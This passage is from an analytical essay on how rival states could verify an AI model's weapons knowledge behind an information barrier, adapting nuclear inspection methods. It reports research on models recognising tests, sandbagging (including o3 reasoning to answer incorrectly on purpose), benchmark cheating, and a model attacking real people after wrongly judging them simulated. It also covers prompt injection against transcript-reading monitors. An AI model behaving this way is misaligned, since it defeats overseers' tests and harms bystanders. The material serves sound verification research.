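A rigged program could defeat that comparison by detecting which mode it is in and behaving well only while inspectors watch the screens, so MacArthur and colleagues required that no processor be able to find out the mode. The software also had to report its intermediate results in open mode, which seems to conflict with this rule. A simple solution is for the software to send out the same results in both modes, whether or not anyone has plugged in a screen.

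The inspector never sees the steps of a secret measurement. It trusts the result because it watched the machine measure a known sample correctly, saw the same lights when that sample was measured with the doors closed, and has good reason to think that nobody changed the machine before the secret object went in.

### Known models on both sides of the threshold

An AI test can use known models in the same way. The inspector takes several public models, retrains them slightly so that nobody else has the exact files, and runs its 2,000 questions on them at home to learn their exact scores. At the inspection, the two sides draw lots for the order in which the machine will test these models and the host's, and nobody enters the order into the machine.

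Some of the known models should have scores close to the pass mark. Suppose someone has rigged the test harness to discard every fifth correct answer, which would let a model with almost 500 correct answers pass. The lights for five known models would be:

| Known model's true score | Correct light | Light from the rigged harness |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Pass | Pass (counts 120) |
| 380 | Pass | Pass (counts 304) |
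| 420 | Fail | Pass (counts 336) |
| 480 | Fail | Pass (counts 384) |
| 900 | Fail | Fail (counts 720) |

An inspector who had brought only the models with 150 and 900 correct answers would have noticed nothing.

The method has the same weakness as the host's rehearsal with stand-ins, because the harness can read the weights and so can recognise a particular model. A host that tampered with the harness would want it to pass the host's own model, and could leave it working correctly for all others. Tests with known models would never reveal that tampering.

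The inspector could make this harder by testing the host's own model on a second set of questions. If these covered school science, any capable model would get far more than 20% right, so the light should show "fail". A harness rigged to pass the host's model on everything would show "pass", which would expose the rigging. To avoid this, the rigged code would have to identify the subject of the questions, which would make it longer and easier to find. The extra verdict would reveal very little about the host's model, since both sides already know what it should be. Testing five known models once each and the host's model twice would take 42 hours, at six hours a run.

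### Replaying a secret sequence of tests

The host may hold the inspector's equipment for weeks. Under the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, an inspector that supplied its own radiation detectors had to send them 30 days ahead. The host could partly disassemble them during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present, and it stored them between uses. The inspector's own checks were mostly to confirm that the detectors responded to a test source.

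Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, propose a stronger check. *Fuzz testing* originally meant feeding random inputs to a program to see whether it crashed. Their version compares a machine with its own earlier behaviour:

1. Before handing over the equipment, the inspector runs it many times with randomly chosen settings and records the results. The inspector keeps the list of settings secret.
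2. The host examines the equipment and perhaps tampers with it.
3. The two sides carry out the inspection.
4. The inspector gets the equipment back, runs it again with the same settings in the same order, and compares the two sets of results.

Unlike hashing, this tests the whole machine at once. A hash of the analysis program will not change if someone alters a software library the program uses or a chip in the detector.

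The team tried this with a gamma-ray detector, a small computer and a weak caesium-137 source. Radioactive decay is random, so two honest runs never match exactly. For each pair of spectra, the team therefore calculated

(1/J) × Σ (a − b)² ÷ (a + b)

where a and b are the counts in the same energy channel before and after, and the sum runs over all J = 1,024 channels. If the only differences are random, the result should be close to 1.

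In the first trial, the rigged software added 10% to the count, but only between 2 and 3 pm, when the imaginary inspection was due. This would hide the removal of a tenth of a weapon's nuclear material. The team made 100 measurements of 30 seconds each and set the computer's clock to random times between 1 and 4 pm. Every value stayed below the alarm threshold of 2 before the tampering, but 38 of the 100 exceeded it afterwards.

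In the second trial, the rigged software compared the total count with the expected number and added or removed counts to bring the two closer. Random detector settings changed the true count, which triggered these corrections. This time 70 of 100 values set off the alarm. However, the team had to raise the threshold to 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted. Even then, the untampered system produced one false alarm at the start.

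Both tricks were easy to trigger, because about a third of the random clock times fell within the rigged hour. If the software had cheated for only one minute of the three hours, 100 random clock times would have had a 57% chance of missing that minute. Vavrek and colleagues point out that their tests, which used caesium, would not have caught software that cheated only when it detected weapons-grade uranium or plutonium.

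They also doubt that the method is much use for information barriers, which typically reduce a measurement to between one and six bits and have few settings to vary. A harness could lose a few correct answers without changing the light. For AI equipment, this test therefore belongs in open mode, where the inspector can replay public models and questions with different clock times and settings and compare every answer. If the machine repeats its calculations exactly, the inspector doesn't have to allow for noise, so a single changed word is enough to raise an alarm. But this test would also miss software that cheats only for the host's model.

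### Choosing one machine in ten

Random selection does not depend on triggering the cheat. Suppose the host supplies ten identical machines. The inspector picks one at random for the test and another to take apart. The choice has to come after the host's last chance to tamper, and neither side should be able to steer it. If the host's model would fail an honest test, the possible outcomes are:

| Rigged machines out of ten | The inspector takes apart a rigged one | A rigged one runs the test and the inspector finds nothing | Neither: an honest machine runs the test and the model fails |
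|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A host that wants to be certain of a pass has to rig all ten machines, but then the inspector is certain to take apart a rigged one. The host's best chance of passing without being caught is 28%, which it gets by rigging five.

If the host has rigged five machines, taking apart five instead of one raises the inspector's chance of finding a rigged one to 99.6%. A single rigged machine would be found only half the time, and there would still be a 10% chance that it was the one running the test. Only adding more machines, or looking inside the one that ran the test, would reduce that 10%.

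These odds assume that taking a machine apart reveals the rigging. That may be realistic for a circuit board, but nobody can yet promise it for an advanced AI chip. If the examination finds only half of all rigged machines, the host is half as likely to be caught.

The Mayak designers prepared for this kind of selection. MacArthur and colleagues required identical, interchangeable processing units, detectors as similar as the makers could manage, and parts that inspectors could easily swap. Vavrek and colleagues mention that spare copies could also each run a different random sequence, to cover more settings in the same time.

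### What 300 clean checks prove

Random checks also work for things that happen constantly, such as the answers a data centre sends out while the host's model is in use. If a share p of them break the rules, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

This drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean checks, the inspector can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below

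3/n

If 300 checks all come back clean, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the answers broke the rules. With 10,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.03%. The limit does not depend on the total number of answers, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. The 95% means that if 1% or more of the answers broke the rules, 300 clean checks in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the host is honest.

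The rule depends on several assumptions. The inspector has to choose the checks at random from everything the host sent out, and the host must not be able to predict them. Traffic that bypasses the recording equipment can never be selected. Each check also has to detect any violation present. If checks detect only half of violations, 300 clean checks bound the rate at 2% instead of 1%. The rule applies only if the checks find no violations. A single violation among 300 checks raises the bound to about 1.6%.

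Even a low violation rate can mean many violations. If the host's model gives ten million answers a day, a 1% rate is 100,000 violations a day, and for some kinds of violation one would be too many. The rule also helps little with rare events. With four weapons tests a year and one machine taken apart each time, ten years without finding a rigged machine would show only that fewer than about 7% of the machines were rigged.

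### Why a cheat who must stay hidden is easier to deter

A 10% chance of discovery sounds feeble, but it may be enough against a state that wants to keep the agreement. Cryptographers call a party that will cheat only if it expects to avoid detection a *covert adversary*. Let G be what the host gains by cheating successfully, L what it loses if the inspector catches it, and c the chance of being caught. On average, cheating pays only if

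c < G/(G + L)

If discovery would cost the host nine times what it stood to gain, a 10% chance of discovery removes the profit.

The risk of being caught also grows with each test. A host whose model is over the limit has to cheat every time, because one honest result would expose it. If each test carries a 10% chance of discovery, the host has only a 1.5% chance of getting through 40 of them. Repetition doesn't protect the host in the same way, because an inspector trying to steal a secret may need to succeed only once.

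The argument fails if the host no longer cares about being caught, for example because it plans to leave the agreement soon. It is also weaker if the host can explain the evidence away, by blaming a rigged chip on a supplier or a wrong verdict on an ordinary fault. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on what counts as proof of tampering.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these checks concern the equipment. Unlike a warhead, an AI model can detect that it is being tested and change its answers. In the invented case, the test would be easy to detect because ordinary users do not ask 2,000 questions in a row about weapons. The model could pass by giving wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The host could train it to do this, or the behavior might emerge in training without the host intending it.

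Current models often suspect that they are being tested. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes that several of the properties that let humans monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

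Suspecting a test is not the same as changing the answers. The evidence on behaviour is thinner, and it points in both directions:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the situation was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.
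- During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. Here the belief that it was in a test seems to have served as an excuse for behaving worse.

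Both cases show that a model can behave very differently when it believes it is being tested, and an inspector cannot assume that the change will be in the safe direction. Neither case involved a model hiding what it knew about weapons.

A model's recognition that it is being tested does not always appear in what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for this recognition in Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the readings linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

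An inspector who sees only a green light has none of this evidence. A model that knows little about weapons passes, but so does one that refuses every question, one that knows the answers but gives wrong ones, and one that writes in its reasoning that it has spotted the test. Testing the known models doesn't help the inspector tell these cases apart, because it checks only that the harness counts correctly. Even with the equipment working as agreed, a known model would also pass if the inspector had trained it to sandbag.

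Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model recognizing a test could directly undermine the test's value as evidence. Even testers who see far more than a verdict have this problem. AISI found that two Anthropic models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it said it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

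Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes, and the barrier keeps that reasoning inside. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best in AISI's tests was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular subjects out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less once they knew a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning to carry out, but getting a quiz question wrong on purpose takes very little reasoning.

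## When pass or fail is not enough

Testers learn much about an AI model from *transcripts*, the records of everything it wrote and did during a test. An information barrier hides these, along with the details of failed runs and the model's internal activity. This may be the strongest objection to using one to test AI, because reading the transcripts has often shown that scores were wrong.

### What transcripts reveal

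*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looked at how 13 models did on a test in which they act as airline customer service agents. It found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the models had to follow. Eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. The average score, which measures how often a model succeeds on all five attempts at a task, was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on those without errors.

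Errors like these would help the host in the invented case, because they lower a model's score. If the key had wrong answers for half of the 2,000 questions, a model that answered 38% of all the questions correctly would score about 19% and pass.

Models can also look ignorant because they refuse tasks or deliberately answer wrongly. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) mentions an audit of 6,390 transcripts in which Britain's AI Security Institute found that a model had refused about 30% of its tasks. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty and concluded, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

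Scores can also be too high. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 3,810 runs with full marks. On one coding test, the audit confirmed cheating in 24% of the tasks Claude Opus 4.7 passed and 73% of those the newer Claude Fable 5 passed. Often, the model had found an existing solution and copied it. The cheating rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The set-ups differed, so these figures are weak evidence about the models' characters, but the scores alone would not have revealed the cheating. Testers make mistakes too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the official software for one test contained examples from the test, which the researchers discovered only after finishing their evaluations.

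*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside testers often get too little access, information and time to be rigorous. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, builds on that work and describes three levels of access. Even the lowest level lets a tester read the model's answers, which the inspector in the invented case would not be able to do.

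### Tests in which the model uses tools for hours

Suppose the two governments add a test that gives the model six hours and a set of software tools to complete a task. Scoring can move inside the barrier if a program can check the result, such as whether a piece of code works. The tools have to move inside too, so the model would search a saved copy of the web instead of the live one. The host then has to trust that the inspector's simulated world is fair, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has broken the tools to make the model fail.

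The end result does not show whether the model cheated or a tool broke, so something also has to read the transcript. Mohl and colleagues note that a single task can use 100 million to a billion tokens, which is too much for a person to read. A transcript that long is also too much to release, because at 17 bits per token, about 470 of the longest ones could hold the entire invented model.

The reader could be another AI model. *Auditor in a box* discusses putting a trusted language model in a trusted box to do the work of a neutral third party. Mohl and colleagues tested how well models read transcripts and found widely varying results. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the cases in which human graders agreed that a model could have passed by guessing, and wrongly flagged 14% of the other transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of the cases with broken tools, perhaps because it lacked background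 on how the test was supposed to work. Newer models may read better, but the two sides would have to measure that themselves by planting faults in public models' transcripts and counting how many the reader found.

Even a good reader would need protection from the model it was reading about. The host could train that model to include instructions to the reader in its work, which Hurel and colleagues call *prompt injection*. The reader's finding should therefore be used only to change a pass or a fail to a third result, "invalid".

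### Tests that human experts score

Some questions about weapons need long answers that only a specialist can judge. Trask and colleagues report that in Google DeepMind's trial this year, the testers' own staff decrypted and scored the answers. A host that had removed its model's safeguards would not allow that, so specialists would have to judge the answers inside the sealed room.

Having people grade the answers would be slow but possible. If each answer ran to about 375 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read 2,000 answers. The two sides could appoint three specialists, one each and one from a third country, and have the machine count an answer as correct if at least two of them judged it correct.

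But their marks would not be neutral. When two members of Luo's team independently judged 39 runs as earned or unearned, they disagreed on five, and the same person was stricter every time. Disagreement at that rate would affect about 260 of 2,000 answers, enough to decide the result for many models. In the weapons test, the host's specialist would also have a reason to mark doubtful answers wrong.

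The greater problem is that the specialists would remember what they saw. The host's specialist would learn the inspector's questions, the inspector's specialist would learn how the unprotected model answers them, and the specialist from the third country might learn about weapons from both. It seems better to have specialists mark public models' answers beforehand and use those marks to train an AI grader, which would do the scoring inside. Both sides would then have to trust that the grader marks the host's model as the specialists would. This is hardest to establish if the host's model is much better than the public ones.

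### Tests that look inside the model

While a model works on an answer, it produces intermediate numbers called *activations*, which may contain signs of knowledge that it is not writing down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers need access to this kind of data because models increasingly recognise tests and adapt their answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) had already made a broader case for examining models' internals.

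Hosts have good reason to be wary of letting testers read a model's internals. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high with that access and medium when testers can only ask questions. They recommend secure enclaves and environments from which nobody can export data, backed by contracts and logs of each session. Their report, which Google supported, does not cover government regulators. Between rival states, the contracts would offer little protection, and logs that the host could read would reveal the inspector's questions.

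Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a form of limited access. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclaves, a tester can:

- record activations
- change them and see how the model's behaviour changes
- see which specialised parts of the model handle each token
- measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input

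The weights stay in the enclave, and software restricts and monitors what leaves. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a similar design, with a standard interface that gives testers measurements but not the weights. According to the paper, the enclaves are ready for use, but somebody still has to build and test the interface.

Speed should not be an obstacle. *vLLM-Lens* describes a measuring tool that completed an evaluation of Kimi-K2.5, which, like the invented model, has a trillion parameters, in under five minutes. Pour Demain ran the tool on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave, where it took 33% longer than outside. Measuring adds more time than the enclave does, because it prevents the chips from using a shortcut that replays many operations at once. On another model, a job that normally took 0.445 seconds took 2.168 seconds with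 both the tool and the enclave, nearly five times as long.

The scoring is arithmetic, so it is easier to move behind the barrier than a specialist's judgement. The inspector would supply a *probe*, a small program that looks for one pattern in the activations, and a light would come on if the pattern appeared on more than an agreed number of questions. But a pattern learned from one model may not carry over to another, so the probe would probably have to be trained on the host's own model, behind the barrier, where the inspector could not check what it had learned. The inspector could gain some confidence by training several public models to hide knowledge and testing whether the same procedure detected this. The host would have to reveal enough about the model's architecture for the probe to fit.

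### When the machine reports an error

At Mayak, the error light would not have shown what had gone wrong. MacArthur and colleagues therefore wanted written procedures for identifying the type of error, measuring again, handling false positives and false negatives, and correcting mistakes without revealing secrets. The system could also give the store's operators a private, more detailed error report, if this did not weaken either side's protection.

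Private reports would be riskier in an AI test. If the host learned that the test harness had crashed on an unusually long chemical formula, it would know something about the questions. The host should get details only about the power, the cooling and its own software.

A host that expects to fail the test may also want the machine to give an error. If a machine that has not been tampered with gives an error in 5% of runs, three errors in a row would happen by chance once in 8,000 times. The agreement could have a third consecutive error trigger a formal dispute. That error should not count as a failed test, because one lasting fault could cause all three.

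### Cheating or a fault?

The *attribution problem* is the difficulty of telling whether the host lied or a machine malfunctioned when a calculation repeated in Cankaya's sealed room does not match the host's records. The difficulty arises because the barrier hides much of the evidence.

Repeating the check on other equipment helps. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 5% chance that the host is cheating, that cheating would cause a mismatch half the time, and that honest equipment causes one 2% of the time. After one mismatch, the chance that the host is cheating is

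(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02)

or 57%. A second mismatch on independent equipment raises it to 97%. But if the two machines share a software fault, the second mismatch adds almost nothing. An honest host would also read the same evidence differently. It knows that it did not cheat, so it would start to suspect the inspector.

### Settling a dispute step by step

Suppose the light shows "fail", but the host's own tests had put the model at 15%. Or it shows "pass", and the inspector has intelligence that the model knows far more than that. The two governments could agree in advance to go through these steps, stopping as soon as one of them settles the matter:

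| Step | What it could settle | What it reveals | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the run on the same machine with the same questions | A temporary fault | One more verdict | Nobody, the first time |
| 2. Test public models on the machine in open mode, with public questions | A fault that affects every model | Nothing about the host's model or the secret questions | Nobody |
| 3. Repeat the run on a second machine from another supplier | A fault or tampering in the first machine | One more verdict, though a second machine now holds both sides' secrets | Either side may reject a particular machine, but not the step |
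| 4. Let third-party reviewers read a sample of transcripts in the sealed room | Wrong answer keys, refusals or scoring mistakes | The sample, to the reviewers; one of five agreed findings, to the governments | Either side, which leaves the result unresolved |
| 5. Show both sides the exact score, then 20 random questions with the model's answers | Disagreement over what counts as a correct answer | The score, some of what the model knows, and 20 questions that the inspector cannot use again | Either side, on the same terms |

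The first three steps can only find problems with the equipment. If the answer key is wrong, every machine will make the same mistake, so somebody has to read the answers.

The five findings in the fourth step might be that the test was sound, the machine was at fault, the questions were at fault, the model refused or held back, or the reviewers could not tell. Reporting one of the five reveals at most 2.3 bits of information. The reviewers would not have to read every transcript. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if reviewers who catch 80% of problems find none in about 75 transcripts, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all the transcripts have a problem. However, 5% of 2,000 questions is 100, which could change the result for a model close to the pass mark, so that model would need a larger sample.

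The right to refuse is the hardest part to negotiate. If a refusal counted as a failed test, the inspector could start a dispute just to force the host to disclose its secrets, but if refusing had no consequences, a host with something to hide would always refuse. Whether the host may deploy the model during a dispute matters just as much. A host that may deploy it will want the dispute to last, while an inspector that can keep a rival's best model out of use has a reason to keep objecting. A deadline for each step and a yearly limit on challenges would restrain both.

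### Can a narrow verdict be enough?

The inspector can meet part of this objection by checking the test at home, because many of the flaws found in transcripts are in the test rather than the model. Kirgis and colleagues found the faulty airline tasks partly by looking for ones that almost every model failed and that better models failed more often. An inspector could run its 2,000 questions on public models, read every answer and correct the answer key before sending the questions to the host.

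But Kirgis and colleagues answer a similar argument by saying that testers cannot foresee every shortcut a more capable model will find. The coding results support them. Among 49 tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed, only the newer model cheated on 25, and only the older model cheated on one. An inspector who had practised on last year's models would have missed most of this cheating. The argument for testing at home is therefore strongest for short questions without tools, where a model has fewer unexpected shortcuts to find, and weak for tasks that last for hours.

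Britain and Norway came to treat a green light as only one part of a warhead inspection. A state inspecting an AI model could likewise combine the pass-or-fail verdict with a probe, checks on which model the host has deployed, and its own intelligence reports. If three checks each miss a forbidden model 40% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only about 6% of the time.

Combining tests adds little if they can all fail for the same reason. A model that hides its knowledge, for example, could defeat the 2,000 questions, the six-hour task and the specialists with the same trick. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access to transcripts, which is roughly what the fourth step does. The two governments could make that step routine for the tests with tools, where a verdict alone is least reliable, and use it in the weapons test only when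 there is a dispute.
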